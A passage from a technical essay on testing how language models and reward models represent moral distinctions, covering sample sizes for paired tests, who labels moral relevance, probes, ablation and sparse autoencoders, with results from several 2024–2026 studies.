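| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Half the weights pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

Pruning made the model comply less often, but only because many of its answers no longer made sense. These figures cover only the harmful half of each pair, so we can't tell from them whether the pruned model still distinguishes harmful inputs from harmless ones. It would have lost the distinction if it also refused 22% of the harmless inputs, but would still be drawing it, though less often, if it refused none of them.

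### How many pairs are enough

Random sampling is a very inefficient way to test rare distinctions. If a case has frequency p, the chance of missing it in n random draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

Answer D has a frequency of 0.001, so testers would need about 3,000 random answers from the medical assistant to have a 95% chance of seeing it. They would need about 3,750 random pairs to have the same chance of seeing C compared with D. A model that cannot tell C from D would still have an even chance of ranking that pair correctly. Five correct rankings in a row would be reasonable evidence against guessing, since guessing would produce them 1 time in 32. Testers would need about 11,500 random pairs to have a 95% chance of getting five that compare C with D, but they could write five themselves in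 an afternoon.

By the same formula, a model that fails on a share q of pairs has probability (1 − q)ⁿ of passing n independent tests. That probability is less than 5% when q is above roughly 3/n, so passing all n tests is evidence against failure rates above that level but doesn't rule out lower ones.

| Pairs tested without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
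| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Elluru and colleagues' 420 pairs cover 38 categories of harm, or about 11 pairs each. A model could therefore score perfectly in one category and still fail nearly a quarter of the time on such cases. For a perfect score to limit the plausible failure rate to 1% in every category, the test would need about 11,400 pairs.

The tests also have to be independent. If testers write 20 versions of each of 15 cases and the model treats all versions of a case alike, they have 15 independent results, not 300, and the limit rises from 1% to 18%. The limit also applies only to the kind of pair they sampled, so 3,000 successes with drug interactions don't show how the model handles allergies.

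Targeted pairs measure how often the model fails when a case occurs. Testers can multiply this rate by the case's frequency to estimate how often the model will fail on that case in use. If the model fails on 1% of C–D pairs and D makes up one answer in a thousand, about one answer in 100,000 is a D that the model misjudges. The estimate no longer holds once a system selects answers by their scores, so testers then need pairs built from the selected answers.

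### Who decides which pairs differ

Every pair needs a label for whether the difference matters, and choosing that label is a moral judgment. Shaw and colleagues call moral irrelevance "highly subjective and contextual". For MORPH-1K, two experts checked 30 of the stories with added details and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. Even unanimous agreement on 30 stories would be consistent with up to about 10% of the rest containing an addition that matters.

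One published example seems to be such a case. Anika's job as a nurse is one of the details added to her story as irrelevant. It could easily matter in a dispute about who should care for ageing relatives, because she has the skills or because she already does such work all day. A model that added it to its list would lose points for what may be good judgment. Similarly, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models blamed the narrator more often after a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". They note that this could be susceptibility to framing or a reasonable response to evidence.

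People who hold different moral theories also disagree about labels. Sen describes two states with equal utilities, one of which involves torture. A strict welfarist would use this pair as an invariance test, while Sen would use it as a sensitivity test. Expertise may not settle such disputes. In Kilov and colleagues' 2025 study, professional philosophers did no better than lay people at identifying morally relevant features, although the judges were also lay people.

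A majority vote on the labels would repeat the problem with pooled preferences. If most of the people labelling pairs have high incomes, they may label a mention of the Pell Grant irrelevant, and a model that discards it will pass the test. Developers can reduce this risk by having the people affected label the pairs, along with specialists, such as pharmacists, who can see consequences that others miss. When these people disagree about a pair, developers should keep it out of the invariance tests and record who thinks the difference matters and why.

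## Reading and editing value representations inside models

Paired cases can show that a model's output stays the same, but not why. If a reward model scores the medical assistant's answers C and D equally, it may have given them nearly the same code, or it may have kept them far apart in a direction that the scoring layer does not use. Developers can fix the second fault by retraining the scoring layer, but the first requires a new code. To find out which fault they have, researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes on.

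### Present, readable and used

A distinction is present if the two cases it separates produce different activations, readable if a simple classifier can extract it from those activations, and used if removing it would change the model's output. Presence is a very weak test, because two different texts almost always produce slightly different activations.

A model's activations can contain a distinction that a linear classifier can't reliably read. For example, if the activations record the two switches of Keeling's bomb as separate numbers, they determine whether it will explode, but a classifier that adds those numbers with fixed weights will sometimes be wrong. If a later layer computes whether the bomb will explode and stores the result as a third number, the classifier can be right every time, even if the score doesn't depend on that number because the scoring layer gives it no weight.

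| Test | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | a simple classifier can read the distinction | the activations may hold it in a form this classifier can't read |
| Ablation | the output depends on the part removed | another part may carry the same information |
| Sparse autoencoder | the activations contain a feature that nobody had to name in advance | the learned list may lack a feature that the model has |

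### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a feature from a model's activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, gives the probability that a case has the feature as σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations and researchers fit w and b to labelled cases.

A linear probe's high accuracy means little without the right comparisons. With 4,096 activations per answer and 200 training answers, the probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new answers counts. The new answers should also include C and D equally often, because at their usual frequencies a probe that labels every answer harmless is right 99.75% of the time. A probe, like a scoring model, may also separate C from D by length alone.

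A probe for morality may also respond to rules of any kind, so *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) includes ordinary social norms as a control. It also tests its moral directions on human-labelled Reddit posts, giving the model only the text of each post.

### ArmoRM's named scores

A probe can even succeed because of how the model was built. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM by fitting 19 linear readers to the final activations of an existing reward model, which they kept fixed. Each reader predicts ratings of one quality, such as honesty or verbosity. A second network uses the prompt to set the weight of each quality in the overall score.

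The audit of ArmoRM described earlier trained new probes to predict from the same activations whether each score was high or low. The probes were right 74–92% of the time, but high accuracy was almost guaranteed because each score is a weighted sum of those activations. The result shows that the scores can be read from the activations, but it isn't evidence that the honesty score measures honesty.

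The audit also seems to have mislabelled some of the scores, so its results for individual scores are unreliable. It reports results for engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which is among the 19 qualities that Wang and colleagues list. The one score it found to predict choices in natural conversations was readability, but the only readability score on the list is for program code.

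Predicting choices is also the wrong test for some qualities. If raters like short answers, an accurate verbosity score will rank the answers they reject above the ones they choose. The audit's better test used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one human-rated quality. The verbosity score ranked 95% of those pairs correctly, compared with 39% in the natural conversations.

The training data are a more reliable guide to what the names mean. Wang and colleagues fitted the honesty score to ratings by GPT-4, and one of the two helpfulness scores to ratings by people in the United States. They kept similar qualities from different datasets separate because the judges had followed different instructions. They found that most of the scores rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen to make the correlation zero on a reference dataset. An adjusted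 score can still favour long answers to questions about drugs if it favours short answers to other questions.

### Ablation and its controls

To learn whether a model uses a distinction, researchers change its activations and see what happens to the output. They often start by averaging the activations for cases that have a feature and subtracting the average for cases that lack it. This gives a direction, which they scale to a vector d of length 1. Ablation then replaces the activations x with

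x − α (d · x) d.

Setting α = 1 removes the component of x along d, and setting α = 2 reverses it. If x is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the results are (0, 4) and (−3, 4).

Any large enough change will disturb a model, so researchers compare an edit's effect with the effect of removing random directions or components, and test the model on tasks the edit should not affect. Errors remain even with these checks. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, that a model may use a feature and still behave normally without it, because another pathway carries the same information.

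They also describe the opposite error, in which an edit changes the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the activations contain two numbers. The first is 1 if an answer has a safety warning and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer reads it. The second determines the score, but in ordinary use it is always 0. A researcher takes an answer without a warning, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the direction (1, 1) with the matching component from an answer with a warning, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The score changes because the edit has made the second number nonzero, but this could be mistaken for evidence that the model normally uses the warning to set the score.

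### When moral value leaks into other judgments

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models distinguish different kinds of "good". They wrote 68 sentences in which morality and grammar vary independently. People rated "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" 8.66 for morality and −7.00 for grammar, on scales from −10 to 10. In another 68 sentences, morality varies independently of the price of a background object. For example, the price of a nurse's watch ranges from $25 to $7,500 while the narrator's act, donating a kidney, stays the same.

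The correlation between moral and grammatical ratings was only 0.05 for people and 0.07 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some other models mixed morality with grammaticality.

| Model | Moral and grammatical ratings | Moral and price ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 | 0.00 |

For grammar, only the first three models differed significantly from people.

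Morality affected the other ratings more than they affected it. In those three models, moral ratings agreed closely with people's (0.91 to 0.97) and hardly depended on grammar, but grammar ratings also correlated with people's moral ratings, at 0.37 to 0.56. Qwen gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. Its price ratings correlated with real prices at 0.78 when it was given only the object, but at 0.24 when the object appeared in a moral story.

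These models still distinguish good deeds from bad ones, and good grammar from bad. But a rating that mixes two qualities can give the same number to cases that differ in both, so a cruel sentence without errors may get the same grammar rating as a kind one with several. It would be worse for a value representation if grammar affected the moral ratings, because the model would then rate people's conduct by how well they write. The ratings showed almost no sign of this, though the moral direction in one of Google's embedding models had a correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings of grammar.

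Cho and colleagues found the same leak in the activations of the three open models, and used ablation to test whether the leak affected the models' ratings. In Qwen's middle layers, ablating the moral direction lowered the model's agreement with people on 464 separate moral scenarios from 0.92 to 0.68, so the model uses that direction for moral judgment. The ablation also improved its ratings of grammaticality and raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Cho and colleagues counted a change as significant only if it exceeded the changes in control tasks, such as rating the sizes of animals.

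The 0.55 figure is for the best layer, so a fresh test would probably show a smaller improvement. The repair also makes moral judgments worse. A developer could therefore apply it to questions about prices, but not to a question that involves both price and harm, such as whether a patient can safely take a cheaper drug.

The leak was already present before the models' final training in following instructions. So preference labels that don't record in what way an answer is good may add to the leak, but they can't be its only cause.

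### One set of heads for many kinds of judgment

Different kinds of judgment can also share components without becoming indistinguishable. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini studied this in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases, one better than the other by some standard. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs concern prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), manners, taste or evidence, and some describe things or situations that don't involve anyone's conduct. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing their intended categories, and 227 pairs passed this check.

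The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They measured each head's contribution as follows:

1. Show the model the worse version, such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", and compare the probabilities of approving and disapproving next words.
2. Run it again, but copy one head's output from a run on the better version. The change in the answer is that head's effect.
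3. Repeat this for every head, then divide the size of each effect by the total for that pair. This gives each head's share.

Comparing shares avoids classifying too many heads as moral. Almost every head has a larger effect on moral pairs than on descriptive ones, so comparing raw effects picked out 442 of the 512 heads in the smallest Llama model as moral.

In each model, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads that had seemed most specific to morality on an earlier set of pairs and tested them on the new ones. Averaged over the models, these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about the other standards (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 0.90. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages reduced the preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on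 the others. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads.

Yet the same models could identify which standard applied. When the prompt gave five example sentences and ended in "is a matter of", they assigned the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81–92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

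A model can use the same component to judge two acts and still represent them differently. Suppose one head writes a number for how bad an act is, and other activations record which standard it violates. A cruel joke and a reckless shortcut might both get −3 for badness, while the other activations differ enough to keep their overall representations far apart. Only something that reads the badness number alone would lose the distinction. A reward model's scoring layer could do that, even though the language model beneath it can name the standard correctly.

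The models' verdicts partly use the standard. When the researchers removed the direction associated with moral words from eight of the smaller models, the preference for the better version of moral pairs fell by 2–11% in seven of them, with less effect or none on other pairs. The standard is therefore readable but contributes little to the verdict. That may be enough to decide which of two similar acts is better, but it could be a problem when an assistant has to be rude to prevent an injury, because it then has to weigh one standard against another.

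The study also shows why researchers need controls when they use a probe to locate a function. A linear classifier could identify the standard from the output of the ten chosen heads 83% of the time. It did equally well with ten random heads, so information about the standard is widespread, and finding it in a head doesn't show that the head specialises in it.

Each of these pairs varies only one standard, so the study couldn't detect the kind of leak that Cho and colleagues found. A combined design, using sentences that vary harm and manners independently, would show whether bad manners distort judgments about harm through the shared heads.

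### What sparse autoencoders can miss

Researchers usually have to name a distinction before they can test for it with probes or ablation. They use sparse autoencoders to look for features that nobody has listed. An autoencoder reconstructs activations h as b + Df, where f lists the feature strengths, most of them zero, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimises the average squared reconstruction error, usually with a limit or penalty on the number of active features.

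Because the error is an average, omitting a rare feature raises it only slightly, just as merging C with D did. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial data in which a method recovered every feature when its settings covered the features' frequencies, but only 3.9% of them when the settings were wrong.

When an autoencoder feature is inactive, the information it represents may still be present, because the autoencoder may split a concept among several features or absorb it into a more specialised one. This weakens Liu and Shukla's evidence that a bottleneck completely removed spurious features, since a probe might still have found them.

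Autoencoders can be particularly poor at representing the difference between two paired cases. Liga and colleagues measured this with

R² = 1 − |δ − δ̂|² / |δ|²,

where δ is the difference between the activations for the two versions of a pair and δ̂ is the difference between their reconstructions. A value of 1 would mean that the autoencoder captured the whole difference. With "morally" in the prompt, the average was below zero for 13 of the 14 autoencoders, so a reconstruction that showed no difference at all would have been more accurate. Without the word, it was between 0.10 and 0.49. The same autoencoders reconstructed individual prompts fairly well. A tester who relied on them could conclude that a model had merged two cases when only the autoencoder had.

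Labels for features can be wrong too. The features that seemed to distinguish moral from neutral prompts mostly tracked the word "morally". They were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for genuine moral cases, and nearly inactive when the word was missing.

### Finding doubtful training pairs

Autoencoders can still be useful for checking preference data. For *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the models' activations. They looked for features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers and had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety. It gave 32 features the highest rating. They then gave each comparison a score, which was higher when the preferred answer showed the safe features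 more strongly than the rejected answer and the unsafe features less strongly.

Training new reward models without the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons raised their safety scores on RewardBench from 92.30 to 94.20 for the smaller model and from 94.86 to 96.46 for the larger. Removing a random 4% instead gave 92.97 and 94.32. Of the five amounts tested, 4% gave the best results. Removing more helped less, probably because it also discarded unusual but informative comparisons. Deliberately mislabelling comparisons chosen by the same score made the reward models worse at judging safety but left them about as good at judging ordinary chat.

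The features are therefore related to safety in this dataset. But Shi and colleagues changed the training data, not the features inside a reward model, so they didn't test whether the original model's scores depended on those features. Their top-ranked feature responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Answer D contains no such content, and a feature for dangerous content may be equally inactive for C and D.

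### How far to trust autoencoders

Some standard benchmarks for comparing autoencoders are unreliable. Chanin (2026) audited six common measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two should not be used. One of them tests whether removing features can eliminate a spurious link, such as one between being a doctor and being male. At some settings, scores on both of the rejected measures fell as the autoencoders received more training. The most reliable measure, which trained simple probes on the autoencoder's features across 113 datasets, still had trouble distinguishing similar autoencoders.

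Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe when developers can already name the distinction. To control a model's output, they suggest first trying directions taken straight from the activations. In a benchmark on controlling which language a model writes in, such directions scored 84.5 and autoencoder features scored 42.3, although the selected versions worked on different layers. Autoencoders make more sense for exploration. If one suggests a distinction nobody had considered, researchers can write pairs of examples that vary it and test it with a probe and ablation.

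### Comparing whole patterns of similarity

An older approach compares the overall pattern of similarities between cases in a model with the pattern in people's judgments. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected moral ratings of 50 actions and judgments of how similar the actions were. They obtained similarities for the same actions from 16 embedding models and four GPT models. For each model, they ranked all 1,225 pairs of actions by similarity and calculated how well the ranking agreed with people's.

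They then gave each set of similarities to a simple learner that chose actions and received people's moral ratings as feedback. For new actions, one version of the learner predicts

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y lists the known values, K the similarities among known actions and K* the similarities between known and new ones. Suppose the only known action is stealing sweets, with a value of −2. If stealing a bicycle and buying sweets both have a similarity of 0.9 to it, the learner gives both a value of −1.8. Two new actions with the same similarities to every known action always get the same value, so the similarities alone can merge them.

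The learner chose better actions, made fewer immoral choices and judged unfamiliar actions more accurately when its similarities between actions were more human-like. This held for most of the ten values tested, including honesty and fairness. The exception was difficulty, where more human-like similarities did not significantly improve predictions for new actions, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard. In simulations, a learner with sufficiently inaccurate similarities did worse than one that ignored similarity.

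Overall agreement can be high even when an important distinction is lost, because each pair of actions is only one of 1,225. Wynn and colleagues asked the GPT models how "related" two actions were, and advice with a crucial warning is closely related to the same advice without it. They also warn against using their data, which came from English speakers in the United States, as a benchmark of whether models are safe or moral.

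Later studies found that a model can give human-like answers without a human-like pattern of similarities. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of sentences often agreed well with people's, but their patterns of similarity agreed much less with people's.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compared the average activations for opposite moral categories in 23 models. Sanctity and degradation pointed in roughly opposite directions in every model, with an average cosine similarity of −0.75. The similarity between care and harm was positive in 18 models and averaged 0.31. A cosine of 0.31 corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees, so a probe might still easily tell care from harm in such a model, although the study describes the result as a failure to separate virtue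 from vice. Ablation could then show whether the model's judgments depend on the difference.
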